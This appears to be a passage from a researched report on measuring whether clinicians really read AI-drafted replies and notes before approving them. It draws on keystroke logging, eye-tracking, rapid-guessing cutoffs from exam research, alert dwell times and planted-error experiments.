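The researchers expected difficult corrections to come with many short pauses, which lower the average pause ratio. To test this, they had a translator with 25 years of experience correct 15 sentences of a software manual. The average pause ratio was 0.60 for sentences with at least four edits and 1.34 for those with two or fewer. The ordinary pause ratio did not differ significantly between the two groups.

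This evidence is weak because it comes from one person and the researchers measured mental effort by the number of edits. More edits usually bring more short pauses, so part of the result may follow from how they measured effort.

The 2014 study used a simpler measure, the number of pauses per word. This correlated at 0.75 with the minimum number of edits per word needed to turn the machine's version into the final one, and at −0.71 with the students' own ratings of each sentence, where a higher number meant easier to correct.

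That study also separated errors that are obvious from the translation alone, such as "he drink the coffee", from errors that can be fixed only by checking the original, such as a mistranslated word. The rate of errors that required the original correlated with pauses per word at 0.56, compared with 0.43 for the others. The same distinction applies to clinical drafts, where a clinician can spot a grammatical slip from the draft alone but needs the chart or their own memory to catch a wrong but plausible dose.

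However, Lacruz and colleagues counted only errors that the students corrected, so overlooked errors did not raise the error rate. The correlations therefore describe how hard people work on the errors they notice, but an auditor usually wants to know about errors they miss.

### How pauses and typing compare with eye movements

Eye-tracking is a more independent test because it records where people look whether or not they type. It usually measures fixations, which are moments when the eyes rest on one spot.

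Vieira (2016), in *How do measures of cognitive effort relate to each other?*, tracked the eyes of ten people, five of them professional translators, as they corrected 41 sentences translated from French into English. The pause ratio fell as other signs of effort rose. People paused an average of 1.7 times, for 11.3 seconds each, in the quarter of sentences with the highest pause ratios, and 20.8 times, for 2.7 seconds each, in the quarter with the lowest.

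The likely cause is sentences that people read but did not change. In 21% of cases nobody typed anything, so the whole time on the sentence counted as one pause and the pause ratio was 1, the highest possible value. Vieira recalculated the ratio using only pauses with typing before and after them. The new ratio rose with effort, correlating at 0.70 with fixations per word and at 0.81 with people's own ratings of mental effort.

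This filter is useful for measuring how hard people work on corrections, but it removes the data an auditor most needs to find unread drafts. It assigns zero to every unchanged sentence, whether someone studied it for 20 seconds or nobody looked at it.

Vieira also measured how closely different people's values agreed for the same sentences, on a scale from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect agreement). Agreement was 0.60 for pauses per word, 0.55 for editing time per word and 0.50 for fixations per word. The difference between pauses and editing time was not significant, so counting pauses may add little if a hospital can already time the review of each draft.

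Moorkens compared time, typing and eye movements in *Eye-Tracking as a Measure of Cognitive Effort for Post-Editing of Machine Translation*. People in Brazil corrected English-to-Portuguese machine translations of two Wikipedia articles. The amount of change in the table below is the minimum number of edits needed to turn the draft into the final text, so it doesn't include edits that someone made and then undid.

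| Correlation between | Four experienced post-editors | Ten students |
|---|---|---|
| Number of fixations and editing time | 0.94 | 0.67 |
| Number of fixations and amount of change | 0.43 | 0.31 |
| Editing time and amount of change | 0.52 | 0.11 |

Time was a much better guide to how much people looked at the text than the amount of change was. Among the students, the amount of change was almost unrelated to time. An auditor who judged attention by edits would have misjudged many of these sentences.

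The individual figures are uncertain, though. The number of fixations and their total duration correlated at only 0.37 for the experienced group, compared with 0.97 for the students, which is strange because more fixations normally take more time. Time may be better evidence of reading in a laboratory than in a clinic, since the researchers asked participants not to leave the room or answer their phones.

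The eye-tracker also showed that 79% of the students' fixations were on the machine's text. In some sessions, coloured labels showed how much editing each sentence was likely to need. On average the labels made no real difference to effort, but when the label was green, meaning little or no editing, some students read the draft without ever looking at the original sentence. If those students also tidied the wording, their keystroke logs would look like evidence of careful review.

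Other comparisons have given mixed results. Cumbreño and Aranberri, in *Comparison of temporal, technical and cognitive dimension measurements for post-editing effort*, measured temporal, technical and cognitive effort for six types of error and found that results from different tools did not always correlate. Rojo López, Vicente López and Hvelplund (2024), in *Measuring cognitive effort in post-editing*, found no significant difference between 25 professionals and 27 students in editing time or fixation duration, so neither measure would have reliably distinguished an experienced reviewer from a novice.

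### Editing AI-written abstracts

Much of this research used machine translation from before large language models. *Process-Oriented Evaluation of AI-Assisted Scientific Writing* (Da Silva, Hazra and colleagues, June 2026) analysed 869 keystroke logs from people editing scientific abstracts, some written by the papers' authors and some by GPT-4o.

The logs came from the experiment for which Hazra and colleagues had built their editor. They chose 45 computer science papers and had GPT-4o write a second abstract for each. They then recruited 300 people, mostly students with a background in computer science, and randomly assigned each to edit either three human abstracts or three AI ones. They excluded three people whose responses were malformed, which left 297. Only some participants learned where the abstracts came from. Everyone could check the abstract against excerpts from the paper shown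 beside it.

Participants received $15, plus another $15 if at least two of three reviewers accepted a randomly chosen one of their abstracts, which gave them a reason to take the work seriously. The experiment produced 891 logs, and Da Silva and colleagues dropped 22 in which they believed the participant had used AI to edit.

The remaining logs held 236,033 edits. The researchers started a new burst after any pause of more than two seconds or any large jump to another part of the text, with corrections for special cases such as a pause in the middle of a word. This produced 3,941 bursts, or between four and five per log. They measured each burst's pauses, cursor movements, types of edit and scope, and used a clustering algorithm to find 16 patterns. These fell into four families:

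| Family | What the editor mainly did | Share of bursts |
|---|---|---|
| Substitution | Replaced text | 30% |
| Expansion | Added text | 28% |
| Pruning | Deleted text | 23% |
| Restructuring | Reworked text on a larger scale, with several kinds of edit | 19% |

The median pause before a burst was 34 seconds, and the median burst lasted 16 seconds. At 238 words per minute, a person can read 135 words in 34 seconds. People were probably reading the abstract or the excerpts during many of these pauses, but the keystroke logs can't confirm this.

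Hazra and colleagues found that when reviewers didn't know the source of an abstract, they edited human abstracts more than AI ones, often because the AI text seemed more readable. When they did know, they edited both by similar amounts. Reviewers were about equally likely to accept abstracts from either source, so the lighter editing of AI text was not obviously a mistake. But the amount of typing partly reflects how fluent a draft seems, and a language model can write fluent sentences that contain factual errors.

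Da Silva and colleagues found that knowing the source also changed the kind of editing done by people with at least a master's degree, who supplied 37% of the data. When these people knew that an abstract came from AI, the share of restructuring was 16 percentage points lower and the share of substitution was 19 points higher. When they knew that it came from a human, the share of restructuring was 11 points higher and the share of substitution was 18 points lower.

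Da Silva and colleagues attribute this to a stigma against AI text. The logs don't record motives, and the editors may have thought a polished AI abstract needed only small repairs. Clinicians generally know a draft comes from AI. If they behave like these editors, a log full of small replacements may reflect how they normally edit such text rather than carelessness.

All this typing did little to improve the abstracts' scores on the researchers' measures of writing quality. Before editing, the AI abstracts scored higher than the human ones on sentence structure and on how clearly each sentence stated who did what. They scored lower on coherence, which covers how well the sentences connect. These differences remained after editing. The only significant changes were in the AI abstracts, which became more concise but less clear about who did what.

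Weak passages improved the most, while the best ones tended to get worse. Some of this would happen even if editors ignored quality, because replacing an unusually bad or good phrase with an ordinary one moves the score toward the average.

The reviewers' decisions did correlate with the number of edits, so the quality scores may have missed some improvements. It's also possible that more careful people both typed more and wrote better.

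The biggest gap in this research for clinical drafts is that nobody planted errors in the abstracts or counted the factual mistakes that editors corrected, so we can't tell whether people who typed more caught more errors. The participants were also trying to make an abstract more acceptable to reviewers, whereas a clinician's most important task is to make sure a draft is true.

### A correction that disappears

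The main advantage of a keystroke log over a comparison of texts is that it keeps changes the reviewer undid. Suppose a drafted reply tells a patient to keep taking 40 mg of a medicine. The physician remembers the dose as 20 mg and types a correction of 40 characters, including spaces, after that sentence: "Your dose is 20 mg once a day, at night."

Before removing the draft's version, the physician opens the patient's medication list and finds that the draft's dose of 40 mg was right. The physician deletes the correction and sends the reply unchanged.

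| Time (seconds) | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | Opens the message and draft |
| 22 | Clicks after the sentence about the dose |
| 24 to 34 | Types 40 characters |
| 36 | Opens the medication list |
| 51 | Returns to the draft |
| 53 to 61 | Presses the backspace key 40 times |
| 68 | Sends the reply |

The hospital's records of this review would differ a good deal:

| Record | What it would contain |
|---|---|
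| Comparison of the draft with the sent reply | No difference |
| Character count of the final text | No typed characters |
| Audit log | Opening, medication list and sending, over 68 seconds |
| Keystroke log | 80 key presses in one place, with a 19-second pause halfway through |

An auditor with only the two texts would group this reply with those that clinicians sent without looking at them. Lacruz and colleagues point out the same weakness in the minimum number of edits. If a translator starts a change and then abandons it, that number is zero, even though the translator has typed and thought.

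The keystroke log and the audit log are stronger evidence together than either is alone. Clinicians might open a medication list out of habit, or type and delete a sentence because they dislike its wording. But if a physician types a correction to a dose, opens the medication list, and then deletes the correction, that sequence is hard to explain unless the physician read the draft's sentence about the dose and checked it. It doesn't show that the physician read the rest of the draft.

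The number of key presses is less informative than their sequence. If the physician had selected the correction and deleted it with a single key, the log would contain 41 key presses instead of 80 for the same amount of checking. If the physician had remembered the right dose from the start, they would have typed nothing and perhaps looked nothing up, even though they had compared the draft with the facts just as well.

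### What an empty log can mean

Keystroke logs don't record reading, so a clinician who reads a correct draft closely and sends it unchanged has the same empty log as one who sends it without looking at it.

An empty keystroke log is stronger evidence that a clinician didn't read a draft when the drafts often need changing. Suppose a careful reader would change 40% of the drafts from one tool. That reader would leave an empty log for the other 60%, while someone who never reads the drafts would leave one every time, so a single empty log is weak evidence. But the careful reader would leave ten in a row only about 0.6% of the time (0.6 to the power of 10), so a run of ten would justify a closer look.

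If the tool improves and only 5% of its drafts need a change, the careful reader would have ten empty logs in a row about 60% of the time, so a run that looked suspicious with the old tool would now be normal. Both calculations use invented rates and treat the drafts as independent. A clinician might get ten simple refill requests in a row, which would make a run of empty logs more likely.

Typing is also weak evidence that a clinician read the whole draft. A clinician who begins every reply by typing "Hi" and the patient's name will have keystrokes in every log, whether or not they read the draft. Even one who changes "utilize" to "use" may have overlooked the dose in the next line.

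An analyst can learn more by looking at what changed and where. Edits only to the greeting and sign-off are no evidence that anyone read the middle. A corrected dose, date or diagnosis is much better evidence of reading, because the clinician most likely compared the draft with the chart or their memory. Sorting edits into these types seems feasible. In the 2014 translation study, two experienced graders classified the errors independently and disagreed on fewer than 5% of them.

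Automatic sorting of edits may be less reliable than sorting by people. Moorkens describes a statistical model that labelled what post-editors were doing from their keystrokes, mouse clicks and eye movements. Ten of twelve experienced people labelled a sample of seven sessions more accurately than the model did. A hospital would normally have no eye-movement data. Modern language models might be better at sorting edits by meaning, but a hospital should test any such program against human graders first.

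Clinicians can also change a draft with little or no typing. A dictated correction may add 30 words with no key presses, and a stored template can add a paragraph with only a few. Before concluding from a log that a clinician made no changes, the analyst should check whether it covers dictation, templates and pasted text.

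## Setting a cutoff for a review that is too short

An auditor needs a cutoff, a review time below which to flag a draft as possibly unread. The cutoff can be the shortest time in which anyone could read the text, or a fraction of the typical review time for that kind of draft. The auditor can also use a statistical model to split the review times into a fast group and a slow one.

Researchers who study computer-based exams have tested such cutoffs the most. Students who don't care about a test often click an answer before they could have read the question, which is called rapid guessing. Soland, Kuhfeld and Rios (2021), in *Comparing different response time threshold setting methods to detect low effort*, trace the method to Wise and Kong, who in 2005 plotted the response times for each question. Nearly every plot had two humps, one of them below ten seconds, and Wise and Kong treated the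 answers in that faster hump as guesses.

### How exam researchers check a cutoff

On exams, a time cutoff can be checked against how often the fast answers are right. A student who guesses blindly on a question with four options is right about 25% of the time. If answers faster than the cutoff are right about that often, they are probably guesses. If they are right much more often, some came from students who knew something.

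Soland and colleagues ran this check on an American reading test, using 7,826 questions and two school years of results from about 729,000 pupils. The test is adaptive, so each pupil gets questions matched to their ability.

| Method | Where it puts the cutoff | Questions for which it found one | Usual cutoff | Flagged answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% rule | 10% of the mean time for the question | 7,826 | Under 10 s | Close to 25% |
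| 30% rule | 30% of the mean time | 7,826 | 20 to 30 s | About 45% |
| Accuracy method | The time at which faster answers stop being right only by chance | 5,987 | Well under 10 s | About 25% |
| Two-group split | The lowest point between the fast and slow humps | 7,597 | 20 to 30 s | About 45% |

The accuracy method scores well partly because it uses chance accuracy to set the cutoff. The 10% rule sets its cutoff without using accuracy at chance, so its result is more impressive.

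The 45% figure may mean that most of the flagged answers weren't blind guesses. Pupils on an adaptive test get roughly half their questions right. If the flagged pupils who weren't guessing also got half right, only about one flagged answer in five was a blind guess (0.2 × 25% + 0.8 × 50% = 45%). The rest may include answers from pupils who read quickly, or who read part of the question and gave up.

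Loose cutoffs are still useful. Soland and colleagues describe an earlier study in which pupils who had shown low effort retook the test soon afterwards. Rescoring the first test without the answers flagged by the 10% rule removed about a third of the distortion in their scores, while looser cutoffs removed two-thirds or more. Soland and colleagues therefore suggest a strict cutoff for decisions about one pupil, such as cancelling a test, and a looser one for research on groups. The same division makes sense for clinicians, because a hospital measuring whether checking has declined since spring can tolerate errors that would be unfair in a complaint against one physician.

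### A physical floor

For a floor, the analyst needs the fastest speed at which anyone can read. The top speeds that Brysbaert reports, 790 words per minute for the median participant and 1,652 for the fastest, give these floors:

| Words in draft | Floor at 790 words per minute | Floor at 1,652 words per minute |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 2 s | 1 s |
| 100 | 8 s | 4 s |
| 160 | 12 s | 6 s |
| 600 | 46 s | 22 s |

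Like words per minute, a floor works badly for short drafts. An unread approval that takes 8 seconds falls below the 790-word floor only if the draft is longer than about 105 words, and below the stricter floor only if it is longer than about 220. Many replies to patients are shorter than 105 words. The auditor can raise the floor by adding the fixed time it takes to open and approve a draft.

Survey researchers use a similar rule to find people who fill in online questionnaires without reading them. One version flags any page that a person answers in less than two seconds per item. *Response Speed and Response Consistency as Mutually Validating Indicators of Data Quality* (2017) supports a lower cutoff of one second per item. Across several questionnaires, people who answered faster than that gave answers that were much less consistent with one another. A person reading 238 words per minute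 reads about four words in one second, and most survey items are longer than that.

A seconds-per-item rule might suit the lists in visit notes better than a word count does. A list of ten medications with their doses could be only 30 words long, which an average reader reads in 8 seconds. At two seconds per medication, the cutoff for that list would be 20 seconds. The two-second figure would need testing before use, because answering a survey item and checking a dose are quite different tasks.

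A review time below the floor means that the clinician didn't read the whole draft during the logged time. It doesn't show that nobody read any of it, because the clinician may have read only the paragraph that mattered, or read the draft somewhere the log doesn't cover.

### A fraction of the typical time

The 10% and 30% rules require only a mean review time, so an analyst can apply them to any draft type with enough past reviews. The adaptive reading test uses the 10% rule, normally with a maximum cutoff of ten seconds. For AI drafts, the analyst can replace the mean with the time predicted by a regression, which already accounts for length, case and reviewer. In the earlier worked example, the regression predicted 41 seconds for a 160-word reply, and the review took 14 seconds. The 10% rule would flag reviews under 4 seconds and the 30% rule those under 12, so neither rule would flag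 this one.

A cutoff based on the ordinary mean can be too high because a few interrupted reviews inflate the mean. In one group of San Diego physicians, the median read time in the three weeks before drafts arrived was 26 seconds, and the middle half of times ranged from 11 to 69 seconds. If the logarithms of these times followed a normal curve, the mean would be about 65 seconds, and 30% of it would be about 20 seconds. A 20-second cutoff would flag roughly 40% of the replies, even though there were no drafts to read yet. A cutoff at 30% of the median, or 8 seconds, would flag about 19%, which is still a lot. A cutoff at 10% of the median would flag under 5%.

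The typical time also falls when unread approvals become common. Suppose an unread approval takes 8 seconds and a proper review takes 48. If 10% of reviews are unread, the mean is 44 seconds and the 30% rule flags every review under about 13 seconds, including all the unread approvals. If 60% are unread, the mean drops to 24 seconds and the cutoff to about 7, so the rule flags none of them. In this example, the rule stops working once slightly more than half of the reviews are unread. The typical time should therefore come from a period or group where there is other reason to think people read the drafts.

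### Splitting the times into two groups

The statistical version of Wise and Kong's plots fits two overlapping bell curves to the logarithms of the times, one for fast responses and one for slow, and sets the cutoff at the lowest point between the peaks. This is appealing because nobody has to pick a percentage or a reading speed.

A model with two groups doesn't always fit best, however. In the reading test, a single curve fitted best for a few hundred questions. For most of the others, three curves fitted better than two, and it isn't clear whether to count the middle group as guessers. The cutoff was above 100 seconds for 13% of questions, and the people below it can hardly all have been guessing.

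Review times could easily form three groups as well: approvals without reading, ordinary reviews, and long reviews with a chart lookup or an interruption. They could also form two groups for reasons unrelated to reading. If a clinic's drafts are either 40-word refill replies or 300-word visit notes, the times will have two peaks even if everyone reads everything. The analyst should therefore adjust the times for length and draft type before splitting them, for example by using the residuals of a regression. Even then, the model only identifies unusually fast reviews, and the analyst still has to show why they were fast.

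Holopainen, Metsämuuronen and colleagues (2026), in *Misclassification Produced by Rapid-Guessing Identification Methods and Their Suitability Under Various Conditions*, tested five methods on simulated exam answers, where they knew which answers were guesses. In the simulations that included guesses, 5% or 10% of the answers were guesses, and 10% is the average in tests that don't count. In those simulations, the two-group split was the most reliable method and came closest to the best possible cutoff. The accuracy method was less reliable, and it was the only one that often set a cutoff when there were no guesses.

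Even the best cutoff misclassifies some answers, because the two groups overlap. In the harder version of the simulation, about a quarter of the guesses took longer than the typical honest answer, so no sensible cutoff could catch them. *Gauging Misclassification in Rapid Guessing Identification in a Fast-Paced Vocabulary Test*, an earlier study by the same group, compared nine methods with an independent measure of how fast each person could react. The methods misclassified 8.0% to 9.6% of answers from Finnish speakers and 8.7% to 16.4% of those from other test-takers. For practical use, Holopainen and colleagues recommend combining a statistical split with the accuracy method.

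### What replaces chance accuracy

An auditor can't tell whether clinicians read AI drafts by counting correct decisions alone. If 95% of drafts need no change, a clinician who approves every draft unread makes the right decision 95% of the time.

The closest substitute for accuracy is the catch rate, the share of known errors that reviewers correct or reject. Someone who doesn't read a draft catches nothing, so the equivalent of chance accuracy is zero instead of 25%. An auditor could take drafts with known errors, such as planted ones, sort their reviews from fastest to slowest, and set the cutoff where the catch rate first rises clearly above zero.

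On an exam, a student can click a right answer as fast as a wrong one, but a clinician needs extra time to fix an error in a draft. Suppose a clinician reads every draft in 12 seconds and takes another 10 to correct a wrong dose. Every review under 15 seconds will then be of a draft the clinician left unchanged, so the catch rate for those reviews will be zero even though the clinician read every draft. The auditor can avoid this by measuring review time only up to the first edit or rejection. The corrected drafts then also have a time of 12 seconds, so they count as fast reviews and the catch rate for that group is no longer zero.

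Exam researchers have also used a benchmark that doesn't depend on errors. The vocabulary study measured people's reaction times in a separate task. A hospital could similarly ask clinicians to open and approve a set of mock drafts without reading them. Real reviews should normally take longer than these mock approvals. Holopainen and colleagues warn that reaction times probably identify only completely thoughtless guesses, not guesses by people who glance at a question and give up. A cutoff based on mock approvals would likewise miss a clinician who reads the first line and signs.

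Surveys are closer to draft review in that most of their questions have no right answer, so survey researchers look for another sign of carelessness. In 2014, Zhang and Conrad found that people who answered too fast also did more straightlining, which means giving the same answer to one question after another. A similar sign in draft review would be a clinician sending, without changes, the kinds of drafts that colleagues nearly always rewrite. If this happens mainly in the shortest reviews, it gives the cutoff some support but doesn't prove it right, because the clinician might disagree with colleagues about style.

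### Dwell time for medication alerts

Health record systems have for years timed the reading of drug-interaction alerts. When a physician orders a drug that interacts with another, an alert may block the screen until the physician responds. McDaniel, Burlison and colleagues (2015), in *Alert dwell time*, proposed measuring the time from when the system generates an alert to when the user dismisses it. Across 25,965 drug-interaction alerts over three years, the median dwell time was 8 seconds, and the range was 1 to 4,913 seconds (about 82 minutes). The longest times presumably include people who walked away.

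In *An experimental investigation of the impact of alert frequency and relevance*, Baysari, Zheng and colleagues report that physicians closed the ten most frequent alerts in a median of 7 seconds, compared with 11 seconds for alerts that appeared only once.

The largest set of times comes from Duke University's hospitals and clinics. *Evaluating the Impact of Interruptive Alerts within a Health System* (Elias, Peterson and colleagues, 2019) studied 1.2 million pop-up alerts over 17 months. It excluded drug-interaction alerts, because the system couldn't time them accurately, and dwell times over ten minutes. Clinicians took under 3 seconds to close 67% of the alerts for inpatients and 39% of those for outpatients.

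Some of the alerts are short enough to read in that time. "Patient's eyes are dilated. Please offer sunglasses" has seven words and takes under 2 seconds to read at 238 words per minute. But one inpatient alert about a missing dosing weight has 36 words, which would take 9 seconds at that speed and nearly 3 seconds at 790 words per minute. The median dwell time for its category was 2.1 seconds. If most alerts in the category are that long, at least half of the dwell times were shorter than the minimum time physically needed to read them.

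A clinician who closes an alert quickly may still have understood it. A physician who has seen the dosing-weight alert a hundred times can recognise it by its shape. Elias and colleagues accept that clinicians may understand familiar alerts within 3 seconds, but think that many who close one in under 2 seconds are acting out of habit.

Dwell time also includes the time clinicians take to respond. Inpatient alerts that they could accept with a click had a median dwell time of 2.2 seconds, compared with 7.1 seconds for those that required typing or a choice from a menu. Alerts about patient safety stayed open longer than others (5.2 seconds versus 2.6), possibly because clinicians took them more seriously, but these alerts were also rarer and more likely to require typing.

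One new outpatient alert, about high blood pressure, had a median dwell time of 10 seconds in its first two months, which fell to 6 seconds in the third month and stayed there. Clinicians may have learned the wording or stopped reading it. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, found that clinicians in New York did not become less likely to follow newly introduced reminders over the following months, though they followed fewer when they received more of them per visit or more repeats for the same patient. The two studies covered different alerts, but together they suggest that people can get faster at a familiar message without starting to ignore it.

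Baysari and colleagues tested speed and accuracy together in an experiment with 127 university students. The students entered 60 simulated drug orders, and alerts interrupted 10%, 50% or 80% of them. Everyone then entered 20 more orders with the same ten alerts. They had to cancel the order if an alert pointed to a real error and override the alert if it didn't.

| Alerts in the first phase | Median dwell time in the second phase | Correct responses |
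|---|---|---|
| 10% of orders | 15.6 s | 86.7% |
| 50% of orders | 10.8 s | 91.1% |
| 80% of orders | 10.2 s | 86.2% |

Students who had seen more alerts spent about a third less time on each one but did no worse, and dwell time didn't predict whether a response was correct. These results suggest that faster reviews are not necessarily worse. But even the fastest group had a median above 10 seconds, so the experiment provides little evidence about the 2-second responses at Duke. The students also had no prior experience with alerts, and the researchers had told them to work as quickly as possible.

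Physicians and researchers often blame alert fatigue when people dismiss warnings quickly. Elias and colleagues doubt that time spent on alerts causes this fatigue, since the median clinician spent less than a minute a month on them. They think interruptions are a more likely cause. Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 junior doctors in Australia for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*. The doctors described recognising alerts by their titles or colours and cancelling them at once. Many didn't feel fatigued by these alerts, and some found an alert useful even though they had dismissed it quickly. Others felt fatigued by alerts that took a long time to understand. A short dwell time therefore doesn't necessarily indicate fatigue.

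Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, examined 22 systematic reviews and found only one that defined a measure of alert fatigue, which was the number of alerts. They propose looking for a lasting fall in the rate of appropriate responses from an earlier baseline. For AI drafts, this would mean tracking the catch rate and treating review time as supporting evidence.

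Drafts differ from alerts in ways that affect the cutoff. A pop-up alert blocks the clinician's work, so the clinician has a strong reason to dismiss it. Amroze and colleagues studied inbox alerts that didn't interrupt anyone, and even those that physicians didn't follow up at once stayed on screen for a median of 15 seconds. Relying on recognition is also riskier with drafts, because a standard alert always has the same text, whereas an AI draft can look familiar and still contain a new mistake.

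### Innocent reasons for a short review

A clinician who reviews a scribe's note straight after a visit can read it quickly because they remember what it should contain, but this advantage fades with the memory. An analyst can compare reviews done within ten minutes of a visit with those done the next day. If the short reviews cluster right after the visit, fresh memory is a plausible explanation. It is much less convincing if they cluster at the end of the week, when the clinician is signing 30 notes in a row.

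A draft may also be routine. Suppose a clinic answers every refill request with the same 90-word reply, changing only 12 words: the patient's name, the drug, the dose and the pharmacy. A clinician who knows the rest by heart can read those 12 words in 3 seconds. The analyst can compare each draft with earlier ones from the same clinic and count only the words that differ. This makes the expected time much shorter, although errors in those 12 words would also do the most harm.

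Other clinicians read only the risky passage. In a 160-word reply, the sentence about the dose might have 25 words and take 6 seconds to read. The clinician has then checked the most dangerous part but signed 135 words that nobody read. Before measuring anything, a hospital should set a policy on whether this counts as a proper review, because otherwise two auditors could reach opposite conclusions about the same 6 seconds.

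Sometimes a colleague has already checked the draft. A nurse may go through drafted replies before a physician sends them, or a resident may correct a note before the supervising physician signs it. The audit log should then show that another user opened the same draft earlier. If the resident spent three minutes on the note, a 10-second review by the supervisor doesn't mean that nobody read it, though the second check may have added little.

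These explanations are most useful when the analyst looks for them before setting the cutoff, because an auditor who flags everyone first and then asks for reasons will mostly learn which clinicians are good at giving reasons. Drafts that a colleague has checked can go into a separate group with their own cutoff, and so can routine refills.

### How often a flag is right

How reliable a flag is depends on three rates: the share of reviews in which the clinician approves the draft without reading it (u), the share of those reviews that the cutoff catches (c), and the share of proper reviews that it wrongly flags (f).

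share of flags that are right = (u × c) ÷ (u × c + (1 − u) × f)

Suppose, in an invented example, that clinicians approved the draft without reading it in 100 of 1,000 reviews. A loose cutoff catches 80% of these and wrongly flags 15% of the proper reviews, while a strict cutoff catches 40% and wrongly flags 1%.

| | Loose cutoff | Strict floor |
|---|---|---|
| Unread approvals flagged (of 100) | 80 | 40 |
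| Proper reviews flagged (of 900) | 135 | 9 |
| Total flags | 215 | 49 |
| Share of flags that are right | 37% | 82% |

The loose cutoff catches twice as many unread approvals as the strict one, but most of its flags are wrong because proper reviews outnumber unread approvals by nine to one. The strict cutoff's flags are usually right, but it misses 60 of the 100 unread approvals, so a lack of flags doesn't mean that everyone is reading the drafts.

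Both cutoffs could come from the same clinic. If unread approvals took a median of about 10 seconds and proper reviews about 32, with a realistic spread around each, a cutoff of 8 seconds would give the strict rates and a cutoff of 17 seconds would give the loose ones. A plot of all the times on a logarithmic scale would have a single hump with no dip between the two groups, so an auditor would see no sign of the unread approvals in it.

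The result also depends heavily on how common unread approvals are:

| Unread approvals | Flags that are right, loose cutoff | Flags that are right, strict floor |
|---|---|---|
| 2% of reviews | 10% | 45% |
| 10% | 37% | 82% |
| 30% | 70% | 94% |

In a department where only 2% of drafts go unread, even the strict floor mostly flags reviews in which the clinician read the draft. An 8-second review is therefore weaker evidence against a clinician there than in a department where many clinicians skip the reading.

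Counting a clinician's flags over many drafts helps show whether they are reviewing them. With the strict floor, a clinician who properly reviews 500 drafts would collect about 5 flags, and one who approves 500 unread would collect about 200. Exam researchers similarly calculate the share of questions on which a student made a real attempt. Soland and colleagues report a reliability of about 0.97 for measures of this kind, which means students who rush some of the questions tend to rush the others too.

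High reliability doesn't protect a clinician who is fast for an innocent reason, because that clinician will be fast every time. The 1% false-flag rate is an average across all clinicians. If ten clinicians each properly review 90 drafts, the strict floor produces nine false flags, and all nine could belong to one very quick reader, who would then be flagged on 10% of their drafts. The auditor would need to find out how many known errors that reader catches before treating the count as evidence of unread drafts.

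## Testing whether short reviews let more errors through

A quick review harms patients only if an error gets through, so the main question is whether quickly reviewed drafts keep more of their errors than slowly reviewed drafts of the same length and difficulty. Answering it requires knowing how long each review took and which errors each draft contained, but event logs record only the times. Most of the evidence therefore comes from planted errors, which researchers put into test drafts to measure what share of them reviewers catch.

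### Planted errors in drafted replies

In 2025, Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care physicians 18 simulated patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply. Four of the drafts contained errors. According to PcMED Project's summary of the experiment, *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, the physicians missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts on average. At least 13 of the 20 missed each one, and only one physician fixed all four. In a survey, 90% of the physicians agreed that the drafts were trustworthy.

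A miss here means the physician sent the reply with the error still in it, whether or not they edited anything else. So the share of faulty drafts sent with no edits at all can't be higher than the two-thirds that physicians missed, and it may be much lower.

*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) reports that physicians in the same experiment caught omissions about as often as factual errors, a quarter to a third of each. This is some evidence against the common view that omissions are harder to catch, but four faulty drafts are too few to settle this.

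Neither account of the experiment gives review times, so these results can't show whether the physicians who missed errors reviewed the drafts more quickly. Even with times, the experiment would have been small for this purpose, with 20 physicians and four faulty drafts making 80 reviews. Splitting them into 40 short and 40 long reviews would give a margin of error of about 21 percentage points on the difference in catch rate. The physician who fixed all four errors may also have been lucky. If every physician had a one-in-three chance of catching each error, there would be a 22% chance that at least one of the 20 caught all four.

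The share of errors that reviewers catch varies widely with the task. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which clinicians who had the source document beside them found 50.4% of omissions, and another in which twelve radiologists found between 42% and 92% of missing words in reports. Wrong AI advice can also mislead people who would otherwise have been right. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 40 mammograms, 12 of them with a deliberately wrong AI rating. With the wrong ratings, inexperienced readers' share of correct answers fell from 79.7% to 19.8%, while that of very experienced readers fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. These results show that people often let AI errors through, but they don't link the misses to review time.

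### An experiment that recorded both time and errors

Few published experiments measure both how long people spent on an AI draft and which errors they left in it. The closest is a small radiology study, *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting* (Acosta, Dogra and colleagues, 2024), in which one radiologist and two residents reported on 20 chest CT scans. Each reader started from a draft that GPT-4 had prepared from the original report for half the scans, and from a standard template for a normal scan for the other half. The researchers had GPT-4 put one to three errors into the drafts for half the cases.

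Reporting time ran from opening the case to signing the report, and an independent radiologist then counted the clinically significant errors in the signed reports. The median time fell from 573 seconds without AI drafts to 435 seconds with them. Reports averaged 0.27 errors with AI drafts and 0.38 without, a difference that could be due to chance.

The error averages amount to about 8 errors in 30 reports and 11 in 29. These are too few to rule out a sizeable change in either direction, so they don't show that readers can save 24% of their time without losing accuracy. The count also combined the readers' own mistakes with planted errors that they had left in, so it can't be used to calculate the share of planted errors they caught.

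Acosta and colleagues also did not compare quick and slow reviews of AI drafts. Of the three readers, one's average time fell from 717 to 398 seconds with the drafts, while another's rose from 947 to 1,015. The published results don't break the errors down by reader, so they can't show whether the reader who sped up most also left the most errors. The readers also probably spent much of their time looking at the scan, which has no equivalent in reviewing a reply to a patient.

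Evidence for visit notes has the same gap. *For the record* cites simulations in which serious errors remained in notes drafted by ambient scribes, and simulation work in which clinicians spent an average of 4.5 minutes editing each draft. It does not relate the errors to editing time.

### Radiologists who read faster

Experimenters can also make people work faster and count what they miss. Radiologists have been the main subjects because their readings are easy to time and a second reader can check them against the same images.

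Radiology Monthly's *Significant Number Of Misses and Mistakes May Occur* (2015) describes an experiment by Sokolovskaya and colleagues in which five radiologists each reported 12 randomly assigned CT scans of the abdomen and pelvis at normal speed and another 12 at a faster speed. They had major misses in 6 of 60 reports at normal speed and 16 of 60 at the faster speed. The difference is about 17 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly 3 to 30 if the reports are treated as independent. Four of the five radiologists did worse at the faster speed.

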